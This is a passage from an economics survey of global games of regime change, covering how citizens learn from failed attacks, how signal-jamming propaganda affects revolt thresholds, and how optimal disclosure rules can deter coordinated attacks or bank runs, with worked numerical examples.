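If citizens learn nothing more, there can be no second attack. For any new threshold, the citizen at the cutoff gives the attack at most a 20 percent chance of success, and she needs 50 percent to join. The table shows what happens as private information accumulates.

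| Private precision β | Standard deviation of private error | Threshold if this were the only chance to attack | Possible thresholds for a second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 | none |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.46 | none |
| 49 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.39 or 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.30 or 0.48 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.25 or 0.49 |

A second attack first becomes possible when β reaches about 48. At that point the attack is already large enough to bring down regimes of strength up to about 0.41, so a very small improvement in information can take the country from a point where nobody would attack to one where 40 percent might. The lower of the two thresholds in each row is unstable in the sense described earlier.

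At β = 100, the regime of strength 0.4 could plausibly fall or survive. It falls if citizens attack when their signals are below about 0.47, because 76 percent of them then attack. It survives if each citizen expects the others not to attack. A regime of strength 0.6 survives in both cases, although 10 percent of citizens may attack it.

Better private information makes a second attack possible partly because citizens then learn less from the regime's survival. With β = 1, a citizen whose signal is 0.4 thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the regime's strength θ is below 0.22, so she learns something when it survives. With β = 100, she thinks the chance is only 3 percent, so she learns little. Better private information also makes her rely less on her initial belief that θ was about 1. Here that makes her more willing to attack, but only because the initial belief favoured the regime.

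### Why the initial belief matters

Suppose instead that z = 0, so that citizens initially expect a regime about to collapse. The first attack then brings down every regime with strength up to about 0.78. Without a first attack, better private information would have made citizens more cautious, and the threshold would have fallen towards 1 − c = 0.5. Any regime that survives the first attack is well above this level, so nobody attacks again and the equilibrium is unique.

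Angeletos and colleagues prove that this contrast is general. If z is low enough, the only attack is in the first period. If z is high enough, any number of attacks is possible, and there are infinitely many equilibria, which differ in the number and dates of the attacks. When c is at most one half, a single value of z, 0.5 in the example, separates the two cases. When c is above one half, there is also an intermediate range of z, where attacks must eventually stop or where a third attack is possible only after some histories. These results hold even though they assume that private information is precise enough in every period for the one-shot game to have a unique equilibrium.

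A two-period game has several equilibria if z is high and private information improves enough between the periods, but only a game with no fixed end can have infinitely many.

The model allows any number of attacks, but later ones can take very long to become possible. Suppose that the second attack in the example happens at β = 100 and fails, which shows that the regime's strength is above 0.477. Even very well-informed citizens can bring down only regimes with strength below 0.5, so a third attack could succeed only if the regime's strength lies between these two values. Such an attack becomes possible only when β reaches roughly 18,000. If each period brings one signal of precision 1, the second attack becomes possible in period 49 and the third in about period 18,000. In this example, a regime that has survived two serious attacks is safe for practical purposes.

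### Calm, danger and timing

These results imply that a regime alternates between phases of calm and phases of danger. After the largest attack possible in a period fails, no attack can occur for some time. This calm lasts longer when private information arrives more slowly. A phase of danger follows, in which an attack can occur but need not. If one occurs and fails, another phase of calm begins. The regime's strength stays constant throughout, so changes in the economy or the army do not explain the shifts between phases.

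Angeletos and colleagues conclude that strength may predict whether a regime eventually falls, but not when attacks happen or how many there are. In the example, regimes weaker than 0.22 fall immediately. The conclusion holds for regimes stronger than 0.5, which survive in every equilibrium of the kind studied but may face attacks at many different dates. If everyone knew θ, any regime with strength up to 1 could fall. Between 0.22 and 0.5, however, strength predicts neither the timing of attacks nor the outcome, because regimes last forever if citizens never attack again and fall if citizens attack in force at a suitable moment.

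A government could end a phase of danger by raising the cost of attacking, but the cost needed rises as citizens become better informed. After the first attack in the example, a cost of 0.5 rules out a second one until β is 48. The cost needed is about 0.56 at β = 100 and 0.65 at β = 400, and it eventually approaches 0.78. Angeletos and colleagues suggest that some policies may therefore postpone a crisis without preventing it. These figures leave out what citizens would infer from the increase in cost itself, which was the subject of the 2006 model.

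In *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, Andrew Little (2017) applies the same logic to military coups. Officers want to join a coup only if other officers join. Once the regime has survived the first period, they all know that it is fairly strong, and they may refrain from rebelling however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to refrain. New regimes are therefore more prone to coups than established ones. Among regimes that survive their early turmoil, conditions that seem to invite coups can have an ambiguous effect, because surviving many early enemies is also stronger evidence that a regime is strong. In other equilibria, coups occur later, so a long quiet period does not prove that a coup has become impossible.

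### News, crowds and shocks

The basic model excludes much of what citizens normally learn. Angeletos and colleagues relax these restrictions one by one, and most of the changes make multiple equilibria more likely.

If there is also a new public signal in each period, the game always has several equilibria, whatever the initial belief, the precision of the signals or the length of the game. Bad enough news makes a further attack possible in any period, but because the regime has survived, there is also always an equilibrium with no further attack. In the example, a second attack is impossible at β = 25 without public news. If everyone sees a public signal with precision 1, a second attack becomes possible when the signal is below about −0.48, which happens about one time in five for a regime of strength 0.4. After a failed attack, the news has to be worse than it otherwise would before citizens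 will attack again. The length of the calm between attacks is random because it depends on the news.

Citizens may also learn how large the last attack was. In *Supplement to "Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change"*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) give each citizen a private or public estimate of its size. A failed attack then has two opposite effects. It discourages another attack by showing that the regime was strong enough to survive, but its size also gives citizens information about how strong the regime is, which can make another attack possible. Private estimates increase β directly. In the example, a second attack becomes possible immediately after the first if citizens typically estimate a 20 percent turnout at between 16 and 24 percent. Failed protests can then lead quickly to new ones, which Angeletos and colleagues call "snowballing". This matters for revolts because people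 who take part usually have some idea of how many others did.

A regime's strength can also change over time. Suppose first that everyone sees a shock that raises or lowers it in each period. These shocks can move the regime into or out of danger. A very bad shock can even make an attack inevitable, which never happens after the first period in the basic model. In the example, if a shock lowers the regime's strength by more than 0.22, citizens with the lowest signals again believe that the regime may collapse by itself, and they attack whatever they expect others to do. The multiple equilibria remain because everyone can still infer from the regime's survival exactly which values of θ to rule out. They also remain if citizens learn about each shock one period late.

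The result is weaker if citizens never see the shocks. A regime may then have survived because it was lucky in that period, so its survival no longer rules out any value of θ. Citizens with very low signals may therefore attack even if they expect no one else to, as in the one-shot game. This makes little difference when the shocks are small, because nearly every equilibrium of the original model has a close counterpart. "Calm" now means, however, that at most a very small attack can occur. But for shocks of any given size, if private information in a period is precise enough, only one outcome is possible in that period.

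More private information can therefore have opposite effects at different stages. With small hidden shocks, the second period has a single possible outcome if private information has barely improved since the first, several if it has improved moderately, and one again if it has become extremely precise. At first, better information makes a new attack possible by reducing the weight citizens give to the failed one. Eventually, it also makes each citizen so unsure of the others' behaviour that the usual global-games argument for a single outcome applies. Hidden shocks seem the realistic case for a dictatorship, where the loyalty of the troops can change without outsiders noticing. But citizens are unlikely ever to have extremely precise private information about that loyalty, so the intermediate case is probably the relevant one.

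In an example in *Informational Puts* (2024), survival is a noisy signal of strength for another reason. A regime under attack can fall at any moment, and the risk is greater if it is weak or if more people attack. Survival therefore suggests that the regime is strong, but a weak regime may have been lucky so far.

Finally, if the regime's strength changes randomly over time and citizens receive private signals about each new value, past signals become hard to summarise in one number. Angeletos and colleagues keep the model solvable by assuming that a new generation of citizens replaces the old one each period, and the original model's equilibria again survive if the changes in strength are small. This version may fit student movements better than currency markets, where traders remember earlier attacks.

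### Dynamic models that keep one equilibrium

Other theorists have extended global games over time and still found a single outcome, in most cases by removing what citizens learn from the regime's survival or by linking the periods differently.

In *A Theory of the Onset of Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998), an attack starts when the economy deteriorates enough. The economy's strength changes at random, but all traders learn it at the end of each period, so they can infer nothing more from the currency's survival. Each period is therefore a separate one-shot game with its own unique equilibrium. Strength determines both the timing of an attack and its result, whereas in the 2007 model an attack can occur this year or next at the same strength.

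Models like this have trouble explaining why crises recur. Frankel (2012), in *Recurrent crises in global games*, points out that if strength follows a random walk, it eventually spends nearly all its time at extreme values where every player has a dominant action, so crises gradually disappear. Adding one large player who never has a dominant action makes them recur. In the 2007 model, crises can recur without such a player, but they also become rarer, because each failed attack leaves fewer regimes that could still fall.

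Mathevet and Steiner (2013), in *Tractable dynamic global games and applications*, study investors who learn privately about a fixed fundamental and repeatedly adjust their investments, subject to frictions such as a tax on transactions. In the critical case, on the boundary between success and failure, total investment is the same for a large family of frictions, so one can compare policies without solving for the whole path of behaviour.

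The closest comparison is *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2024). Its model makes today's payoffs depend on what others did in the last period, as when earlier sales of a currency have already drained the central bank's reserves. The risky action pays θ plus the share of people who took it last period, and the safe action pays c. People learn about θ privately and do not see the past shares. Because they respond only to the past, they can't coordinate on a new expectation today, and each starting point leads to a single path of play.

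The starting point may or may not matter in the long run. Let ηₜ be the standard deviation of each person's belief about θ in period t. Those payoffs imply that the cutoff for taking the risky action moves each period by

xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = √(ηₜ² + ηₜ₋₁²) · Φ⁻¹(c − xₜ).

The cutoff moves towards c − ½, the risk-dominant point, in steps proportional to ηₜ. If learning is slow, the steps can add up to any distance, so the cutoff reaches that point. If learning is fast, the steps shrink so quickly that the cutoff stops short, and an early panic can have permanent effects. Koh and colleagues show that the dividing line between slow and fast learning is a precision that grows with the square of time. Learning is slow if people receive one equally precise signal per period, and fast if they meet at random each period and share everything they know.

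Koh and colleagues cite Iyer and Puri's study of minute-by-minute withdrawals from an Indian bank as evidence that people do respond to past behaviour. Depositors' decisions to run depended partly on how many others had already run. This finding doesn't rule out the 2007 mechanism, because depositors who see a queue also learn something about the bank.

In a regime change game by the economist Chong Huang, learning from what others have done can lead people into inefficient herds. If they can also keep learning individually, there is an equilibrium in which such herds disappear and coordination almost surely succeeds. In the 2007 model, by contrast, citizens may stay home forever however much they learn privately, because each expects the others to do the same.

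Koh and colleagues also show that when signals are precise, nearly everyone may take the same action for a long time and then switch almost at once, even though there is only one equilibrium. In the 2007 model, the same pattern arises when expectations shift during a phase of danger after a long calm. A sudden uprising after years of quiet is therefore consistent with both models. But in the 2007 model, a failed attack discourages the next one unless citizens learn enough in the meantime, while in the model of Koh and colleagues, a large attack weakens the regime and encourages more people to join.

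## Propaganda that biases private signals

In the models so far, a citizen's private signal about the regime was unbiased, and the regime could influence her only through actions she could see. Many regimes also bias the signal itself by pressuring editors, staging shows of loyalty and making unwilling generals appear on parade. Citizens know that this happens, but they cannot observe how much it affected what they saw. Economists call this kind of hidden action, which takes effort or resources, signal jamming. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) adds it to the revolt game.

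### The regime's choice and the citizen's inference

The regime learns its strength θ and can then add an amount a to every citizen's signal at cost C(a). Citizens start with an uninformative prior about θ, and each sees only x = θ + a + error, where the errors have precision β as before. Citizens get the usual payoffs, with c as the cost of attacking. The regime gets θ − A − C(a) if it survives and −C(a) if it falls, as in the 2006 policy game.

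In the example below, c = 0.5 and the errors in private signals have standard deviation 0.1 (precision β = 100). Propaganda follows C(a) = a, so appearing 0.1 stronger lowers a regime's payoff by 0.1. Without propaganda, regimes with strength below 0.5 would fall.

Suppose citizens attack if their signals are below x*. The attack is then Φ(√β(x* − θ − a)). A regime that is going to fall spends nothing, while one that is going to survive chooses a to make the attack and the cost of propaganda together as small as possible. If C(a) = ka, it adds propaganda until

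√β φ(√β(x* − θ − a)) = k,

where φ is the standard normal density. The left side measures how many citizens are close enough to the cutoff for a little more propaganda to keep them home. The solution is

θ + a = x* + γ, with γ = √(ln(β/(2πk²))/β).

The right side doesn't contain θ, so all regimes that use propaganda aim for the same average signal. If β is below 2πk², signals are so noisy that propaganda is never worthwhile.

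The weakest regime that survives, θ*, gains nothing from surviving, so its strength equals its total loss:

θ* = min over a of [Φ(√β(x* − θ* − a)) + C(a)].

A citizen whose signal is exactly x* must think that the regime will fall with probability c. The regimes that fall use no propaganda, and their weight in her beliefs is Φ(√β(θ* − x*)). The weight of the surviving regimes is the integral of √β φ(√β(x* − θ − a(θ))) over all θ above θ*, which looks awkward because a varies with θ. But the integrand is also the rate at which a surviving regime's total loss declines as its strength rises. That loss goes from θ* at the threshold to zero for very strong regimes, so the integral is simply θ*. Her condition is

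Φ(√β(θ* − x*)) / [Φ(√β(θ* − x*)) + θ*] = c.

In the example, θ* is about 0.27 and x* about 0.33. Regimes with strength between 0.27 and 0.50 use propaganda, and all of them produce an average signal of 0.50. A regime with strength 0.4 would fall without propaganda, because 84 percent of citizens would attack it. With propaganda, it spends 0.10, 5 percent attack, and it survives.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

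Both conditions depend on x* only through the difference θ* − x*. As this difference grows, θ* falls in the regime's condition, because a lower cutoff means a smaller attack, and rises in the citizen's condition. At most one pair of θ* and x* can therefore satisfy both. Edmond (2011), the working paper that preceded the article, also shows by elimination that there is no other form of equilibrium.

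In the 2006 model, the regime's action also depends on its strength, but the equilibria form a continuum because citizens see the policy separately from their signal about θ and can disregard the policy, as they do in the equilibrium without intervention. Citizens in Edmond's game see only the sum of strength and propaganda, so they cannot disregard the propaganda without also disregarding the only information they have.

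Edmond points out in a 2007 draft that an equilibrium without propaganda cannot exist. If citizens in the example expected no propaganda and attacked on signals below 0.5, a regime of strength 0.4 could spend 0.27 on propaganda, cut the attack to 5 percent and survive with a payoff of about 0.09. It would therefore choose to use propaganda.

### Why propaganda works on rational citizens

Citizens in this model correct for propaganda. If a citizen with a signal of 0.33 took it at face value, she would put the chance that the regime falls at 27 percent. In equilibrium she puts it at 50 percent, because a regime with strength between 0.27 and 0.50 would have raised the average signal, and signals as low as hers would be rare.

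A citizen who knows that propaganda biases her signal still doesn't know how much to subtract. The weakest surviving regime adds 0.23, one of strength 0.4 adds 0.10, and one of strength 0.5 adds almost nothing. If all of them added the same amount, citizens could remove it exactly. This happens in Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, where workers try hard to look able but don't know their own talent. They all choose the same effort, so employers correctly subtract it.

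Edmond's other reason is that citizens act separately. If the cost of propaganda is strictly convex, stronger regimes always produce higher average signals. A single opponent able to bring down any regime weaker than 1 could therefore infer θ from a very precise signal and attack whenever θ was below 1. Citizens acting separately must also predict what the others will do.

If the citizens in the example were naive, taking their signals at face value and attacking whenever these fell below 0.5, regimes of strength 0.36 and above could save themselves with propaganda. Rational citizens foresee this. If only regimes below 0.36 fall, a rational citizen attacks only on signals below about 0.46, even after correcting for propaganda. With this lower cutoff, regimes need less propaganda to keep people home, so those down to 0.34 survive. Citizens then become still more cautious, and the process continues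 until regimes down to 0.27 survive. Rational citizens therefore bring down fewer regimes than naive ones would, since naive citizens keep turning out in the mistaken belief that regimes up to 0.5 are about to fall.

More precise private signals widen the gap between naive and rational citizens. When the errors in those signals have a standard deviation of 0.01, naive citizens still bring down regimes with strength up to about 0.27, while rational citizens bring down only those below 0.05. In the limit of perfect precision, every regime with positive strength survives if citizens are rational, however little an attack costs them. At c = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, regimes above 0.06 survive, whereas without propaganda those below 0.9 would fall. When signals are precise, a small bias moves nearly all of them across the cutoff for attacking.

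### Quantity and reliability

Edmond's working paper separates two ways in which information can improve, its quantity and its reliability. Each citizen reads N media outlets, which make independent errors. The precision β of a citizen's average signal is proportional to N, so Edmond calls β the quantity of information. The outlets care about both the truth and the regime's wishes. If the regime wants them to report θ + â, each reports θ + (1 − r)â, where r is the weight it gives to the truth. To move reports by a, the regime has to push by a/(1 − r). If each unit of pressure costs 1, the marginal cost of propaganda is k = 1/(1 − r), which Edmond uses to measure reliability. A fully compliant press has k = 1, and one that gives the truth half the weight has k = 2.

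The regime cares about the size of a push relative to the noise in citizens' signals. If we measure propaganda in standard deviations of that noise, β and k enter both equilibrium conditions only through k/√β, so doubling reliability (k) exactly offsets a fourfold rise in quantity (β). For small changes, a one percent rise in reliability moves the threshold θ* twice as much as a one percent rise in quantity, in the opposite direction. The table shows this for c = 0.5.

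| Change from the first row | Reliability k | Quantity β | Regimes fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 0.27 |
| Four times the quantity | 1 | 400 | 0.17 |
| Twice the reliability | 2 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Twice of each | 2 | 200 | 0.34 |
| Twice the reliability, four times the quantity | 2 | 400 | 0.27 |

Edmond proves the result for linear costs, but the same substitution works for any cost function of the pressure a/(1 − r). The factor of two comes from measuring quantity by precision and would disappear if we used the standard deviation of the error instead. The percentages refer to k rather than r, so raising a press's r from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as doubling its reliability. The result concerns the threshold, and the effect on a regime's chance of survival also depends on how likely strengths near the threshold are.

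### What this implies for new media

Edmond uses the result to distinguish two kinds of information revolution. Radio and cinema gave people more information, but it was less reliable because governments could easily control the channels. Both changes helped regimes. The Nazi government subsidised cheap radio sets, and by 1939 about 70 percent of German households owned one, the highest share in the world. Social media also increase the quantity of information, but if they are harder to control, they increase its reliability too. If both rise by about the same percentage, more regimes fall. A regime gains only if the percentage increase in quantity is more than twice the percentage increase in reliability.

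The hopeful conclusion thus depends on decentralised media being hard to manipulate, and Edmond's own examples give this mixed support. During the Iranian protests of 2009, the authorities used Twitter to spread disinformation. In Egypt, all Google services were inaccessible for five days from 28 January 2011, at the height of the protests against Mubarak. A shutdown is an odd step for a regime that benefits from precise information. It makes more sense if the government feared that people would use the internet to organise, which the model leaves out.

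The published article instead compares more precise signals with more numerous ones, and assumes that each extra signal makes manipulation more expensive. More precise signals help the regime once they are precise enough, while more numerous ones hurt it unless controlling information has strong economies of scale. With linear costs, this exception requires the cost of manipulation to rise more slowly than the square root of the number of signals. Influencing four times as many outlets, for example, must cost less than twice as much. A state that owns every television channel might meet that condition, and so might one that runs thousands of automated accounts from a single office.

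The working paper also gives citizens outlets that the regime cannot manipulate. If the signals from these outlets are precise enough, the threshold is the same as in the game without propaganda. In Edmond's numerical examples, however, regimes still gain from propaganda when these signals are five times as precise as the manipulated ones.

### When propaganda saves nobody

In equilibrium, propaganda never makes a regime easier to overthrow, and it saves regimes only if the weakest survivor uses it. A regime can always choose a = 0, so the weakest survivor's loss is at most the attack it would face without propaganda, Φ(√β(x* − θ*)). Combined with the citizen's equilibrium condition, this gives θ* ≤ 1 − c, with equality only if the weakest survivor uses no propaganda.

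Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, work out when that happens. For linear costs, their theorem gives two critical levels of the cost of attacking. Above the higher one, no regime uses propaganda. Between the two, propaganda is effective, meaning it lowers the strength threshold. Below the lower one, regimes use propaganda, but the same regimes survive as without it. The table uses k = 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, for which the critical levels are about 0.14 and 0.70.

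| Cost of attacking c | Regimes fall below, without propaganda | Regimes fall below, with propaganda | Regimes that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 to 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 to 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |

When citizens give up little by attacking, nearly all of them attack the weakest regime that survives. That regime uses no propaganda, because its average signal is so far below the cutoff for attacking that a small amount would deter few people and a large amount would take too many resources. Somewhat stronger regimes do use propaganda. It reduces the attack on a regime of strength 0.95 from 78 percent of citizens to 30 percent, but that regime would have survived anyway. This propaganda doesn't change the cutoff, because it makes the weaker of these regimes more likely to produce a signal at the cutoff and the stronger ones less likely, and the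 two effects cancel exactly.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the first bit of propaganda has a positive marginal cost, C′(0) > 0. In an earlier version of the work, Kyriazis and Lou show that propaganda is always effective if C′(0) = 0, because the weakest surviving regime then always gains from using at least a little. Edmond's general model allows either case, and his main numerical example, C(a) = a²/2, has C′(0) = 0.

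His linear example does not, and there the two accounts conflict. The 2011 paper concludes that for c below one half, propaganda lowers the threshold as soon as signals are precise enough for any regime to use it. It applies the first-order condition to every surviving regime below x* + γ without checking whether doing nothing would be better. In the first row of the table, a regime of strength 0.91 would then spend 0.59 to reduce the attack from 88 to 30 percent, for a total loss of 0.90, compared with 0.88 if it did nothing. Kyriazis and Lou are right here. The 2011 paper's claim that propaganda backfires when costs are strictly convex and signals are poor must also be wrong, since it would need a threshold above 1 − c. As signals become uninformative, propaganda becomes hardly worth using, and the threshold approaches 1 − c.

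Edmond's main conclusion still holds after the correction. The lower critical level goes to zero as signals become precise, and Kyriazis and Lou agree that propaganda then saves every regime that could possibly be saved. In the first example of this section (k = 1), the level is already far below any cost of attacking that could matter. Useless propaganda is therefore found in countries where manipulation is costly, information is poor and protest is nearly safe, a rare combination among dictatorships. It may be more common in banking, where a depositor risks little by withdrawing early. Kyriazis and Lou have in mind banks that hide losses or make their accounts look better than they are.

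A later summary by Kyriazis extends the analysis to a wider class of games, and the result no longer depends on whether manipulating regimes all imitate the same type. For uniqueness, it also requires that a stronger regime's advantage outweigh the largest shift in the attack that propaganda could cause. Otherwise a stronger regime may fall while a weaker one survives.

### An opposition that answers back

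*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) adds an opposition leader who also knows θ and can push citizens' signals down while the regime pushes them up. A signal is now θ + y − z + error, where y is the regime's propaganda and z is the opposition's counter-propaganda. Both have quadratic costs. The opposition's cost is ψz²/2, and it gets a prize B if the regime falls.

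Some citizens are committed and attack the regime regardless of what they hear. Their share of the population, q, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The other citizens learn q before they decide, but the regime and the opposition choose their messages without knowing it. Without any messages, the threshold is 1 − c + cq, so at c = 0.5 it rises from 0.5 to 0.6 if a fifth of citizens are committed.

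Let S be the share of uncommitted citizens who attack. The regime survives if q is below

q* = (θ − S)/(1 − S),

and because q is uniform, q* is also its chance of surviving. The best choices are

y = √β φ(√β(x* − θ)) · q*(1 − q*/2) and z = (B/ψ) √β φ(√β(x* − θ)) · (1 − θ)/(1 − S)².

The regime's propaganda goes to zero as its chance of survival does, since it benefits from a smaller attack only if it survives. The opposition wants the regime to fall, and each additional attacker still makes that more likely. Suppose β = 1, B = ψ and half of the uncommitted citizens attack. A regime of strength 0.9 survives with probability 80 percent, and the two sides use similar amounts of propaganda, 0.19 for the regime and 0.16 for the opposition. At strength 0.55, the regime survives with probability 10 percent, and the amounts are 0.04 and 0.72.

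Lukyanov and Makhmudova also give an exact solution for c = 0.5 in which both sides push equally hard at the "tipping point". It appears to conflict with their main result because the two describe different regimes. With B = ψ, the regime in the exact solution has a 76 percent chance of surviving, so it is not close to collapse.

Citizens in this model naively treat their signals as if nobody had tampered with them, which Lukyanov and Makhmudova call a serious drawback. But the result that doomed regimes spend nothing on propaganda does not depend on this assumption. Edmond's working paper has a version with an opposition and fully rational citizens, in which regimes below the threshold also spend nothing while the opposition continues to spend. There the regime's propaganda stops abruptly at the threshold because the regime can predict the attack exactly. In the later model it fades out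 gradually because nobody knows how many committed attackers there are. The opposition in Edmond's version raises the threshold, but when signals are precise the regime is still better off than in a game without manipulation.

The sizes of the effects depend on the assumption that citizens are naive. Each unit of propaganda moves their impressions by a full unit, so the formulas for y and z would not hold if citizens corrected for it. Lukyanov and Makhmudova suspect that the assumption overstates the power of propaganda. That is a natural suspicion for a single listener, but in Edmond's game naive citizens overthrew more regimes than rational ones did, so the assumption could overstate or understate that power.

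The naivety assumption is also inconsistent with one of their own examples. The official result of the 2020 Belarusian election gave Lukashenko more than 80 percent of the vote, which was so implausible that it set off mass protests. Citizens who take every message at face value would have believed it. Edmond's rational citizens would not have protested in response either, because propaganda in his model can fail to save a regime but cannot bring one down.

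## Disclosure rules chosen in advance by the regime

In Edmond's game, a regime chooses its propaganda after learning its strength. Suppose instead that, before it knows how strong it is, the regime must commit to a rule specifying which messages citizens will receive at each possible strength. A bank supervisor is in roughly this position when it publishes a stress test's method and pass mark before seeing any bank's figures. Economists call the choice of such a rule information design, and whoever chooses it the designer.

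Committing to a rule removes the signalling of the 2006 model, where what citizens learned from the policy depended on which regimes they expected to intervene. The regime chooses the rule before it knows its strength θ, so the choice reveals nothing about θ, and citizens interpret each message using Bayes' rule. If the rule sends a certain message only when θ is above 0.3, citizens who receive it can infer that θ is above 0.3, whatever they expect.

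Citizens still have to coordinate, and both revolt and calm may be equilibria after the same message. If the designer could count on calm, her task would be trivial, because whenever θ is above 0, everyone staying home is an equilibrium even if she says nothing. Most of this literature therefore judges each disclosure rule by the equilibrium with the largest attack. One can find that equilibrium by running the elimination argument from one end only, starting from the supposition that everyone attacks. The citizens who attack are then those whom no round persuades to stay home.

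### Telling some citizens slightly more than the truth

*Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (Li, Song and Zhao, 2022) derives the best disclosure rule for a designer who is the citizens' only source of information and can send different messages to different citizens. Citizens have the usual payoffs. A regime survives an attack exactly equal to its strength, and an indifferent citizen stays home.

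A small example shows how the rule works. Let c = 0.5, and let the regime's strength be 1.2 with probability 10 percent and 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5 with probability 30 percent each. If citizens hear nothing, a mass attack is an equilibrium, because it would succeed nine times out of ten. Now suppose that the regime tells some citizens its true strength and the others the next higher value, in these proportions:

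| True strength | Probability | Hear "1.2" | Hear "0.9" | Hear "0.7" | Hear "0.5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10% | 100% | | | |
| 0.9 | 30% | 10% | 90% | | |
| 0.7 | 30% | | 30% | 70% | |
| 0.5 | 30% | | | 50% | 50% |

Citizens know these proportions, so nobody takes a message at face value. They can reason as follows:

1. A citizen who hears "1.2" knows that the true strength is 1.2 or 0.9. The odds are 10 to 3, so even if everyone else attacks, the regime falls with a probability of only 23 percent. She stays home.
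2. A citizen who hears "0.9" knows that the true strength is 0.9 or 0.7. If it is 0.9, a tenth of citizens have heard "1.2" and are staying home, so the attack cannot exceed 90 percent and must fail. It can succeed only if the strength is 0.7, which has a probability of 25 percent. She stays home too.
3. A citizen who hears "0.7" knows that a regime of strength 0.7 is now safe, because 30 percent of citizens have heard "0.9". The attack can succeed only against a regime of strength 0.5, which has a probability of 42 percent, so she also stays home.
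4. A citizen who hears "0.5" knows the regime's strength exactly. She also knows that half the population has heard "0.7" and will not come, so she stays home.

Every regime survives, even in the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. Only the regime of strength 1.2 could withstand an attack by everybody, and it directly protects the regime of strength 0.9. Once that regime is safe, it protects the next one down, and so on.

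This works only if the messages differ. If the regime simply told everyone to stay home, the intended actions would be the same, but each person would know that all the others had heard the same uninformative advice, so a mass attack would again be an equilibrium.

With a continuous range of strengths, the best rule has the same form. It divides strengths below 1 into intervals, and a regime of strength θ sends the true interval to a share θ of citizens and the next higher interval to the rest. The share who get the exaggerated message, 1 − θ, is the smallest that makes the regime safe. Regimes weaker than a threshold θ* send a message that reveals their weakness, and everybody attacks them.

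The threshold follows from adding up the steps of the chain. At each step, at most a fraction c of the people who hear a message can be hearing an exaggeration, since otherwise they would attack. Over all surviving regimes, the average of 1 − θ (counted as zero for regimes above 1) is therefore at most c. The best rule uses up this allowance, so unless it can save every regime,

E[min(θ, 1) | θ > θ*] = 1 − c.

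*Implementation via Information Design Using Global Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2022) reaches the same threshold with a different rule. The designer first announces whether the regime's strength θ is above θ*. If it is, she scrambles θ into a new number that reveals almost nothing about it, and each citizen sees that number with a small private error. By the usual global-games argument, everyone then stays home. This rule also works in coordination games other than regime change, but Li and colleagues' rule is the only optimal one when the designer has a limited number of messages.

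### Why public messages save fewer regimes

If everyone in the four-regime example must receive the same message, citizens stay home in the worst equilibrium only if that message leaves at least a one-half chance that the regime's strength is 1.2. The probability that the regime is weaker and sends the same message as a regime of strength 1.2 can therefore be at most 10 percent, so a public rule saves a weak regime at most one time in nine.

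Public messages are inefficient in two ways. First, a regime of strength 0.9 needs to discourage only 10 percent of citizens, but a public message has to mislead all of them. Second, because everyone hears the same message, no citizen wonders whether others have heard something more discouraging, so saving one regime can't help save another.

The next table applies Li and colleagues' equations to their case in which θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.1 and c is one sixth.

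| Rule | Regimes fall below | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.00 | 9% |
| Best public rule | 0.98 | 11% |
| Two private messages | 0.80 | 27% |
| Three private messages | 0.67 | 40% |
| Four private messages | 0.61 | 44% |
| Any number of private messages | 0.59 | 47% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few messages, so the result depends less on citizens being able to reason through an endless chain. With a limited number of messages, some regimes survive large attacks. Under the three-message rule, for example, a regime of strength 0.7 survives an attack by 70 percent of citizens.

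Private messages keep their advantage even when invincible regimes are very rare. If θ is almost certain to be below 1 and is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a public rule saves almost no regimes. The private rule still saves every regime if c is above one half, because an arbitrarily small chance of an invincible regime is enough to start the chain.

### Announcements to citizens with their own information

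These results assume that citizens know only what the regime tells them. *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games* (Goldstein and Huang, 2016) instead gives people private signals. The policy maker can only commit publicly to abandon the regime if its strength, θ, is below some level θ̂. When people see that she has not abandoned it, they know that θ is above θ̂. Citizens in the 2007 dynamic model learned the same kind of thing when the regime survived an attack, but here no attack is needed.

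The basic revolt game shows how much this can achieve. For an attack that brings down regimes up to strength t to be an equilibrium, the citizen at the cutoff must give it a probability of success of exactly c. Without the rule, that probability is 1 − t. With the rule, it is

1 − t / Φ(Φ⁻¹(t) + (t − θ̂)/σ).

The policy maker needs the lowest θ̂ that keeps this below c for every t above θ̂. With c = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, θ̂ is about 0.31. Regimes between 0.31 and 0.5, which would have fallen without the rule, survive without being attacked. With σ = 0.01, θ̂ is about 0.47, so the rule saves only regimes between about 0.47 and 0.5, because well-informed citizens learn little from the regime's survival, as in the dynamic model.

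Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, allow any public disclosure rule, not just a single cutoff. Their main example is a stress test. Investors decide whether to leave their money in a bank, which fails if the share who withdraw exceeds θ. As before, the designer assumes that investors will respond in the way worst for the designer.

They prove that the policy maker loses nothing by making all investors act alike. Any disclosure rule can be changed so that each message also announces whether the bank would survive the investors' worst response to the original message. If it would, each investor can rule out the cases in which staying would have lost her money, while the relative odds of the remaining cases do not change. Anyone who would have stayed under the old rule therefore still does, at every round of eliminating dominated strategies.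 Those who would have withdrawn now know that the bank survives even if they do, so they stay too. If the announcement is unfavourable, everyone withdraws from a bank that would have failed anyway. The same banks survive, and no investor is worse off.

This result is not obvious, because a public announcement also changes what investors think others believe, which might have made a run easier to coordinate. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) also find that everyone acts alike under the best rule in their general theory of games with two actions. Investors who stay do so for different reasons. Some are confident that the bank could survive any run, while others stay only because they expect the confident ones to. If the supervisor published enough detail for everyone to agree on the bank's exact strength, a run on a bank of middling strength would again be an equilibrium.

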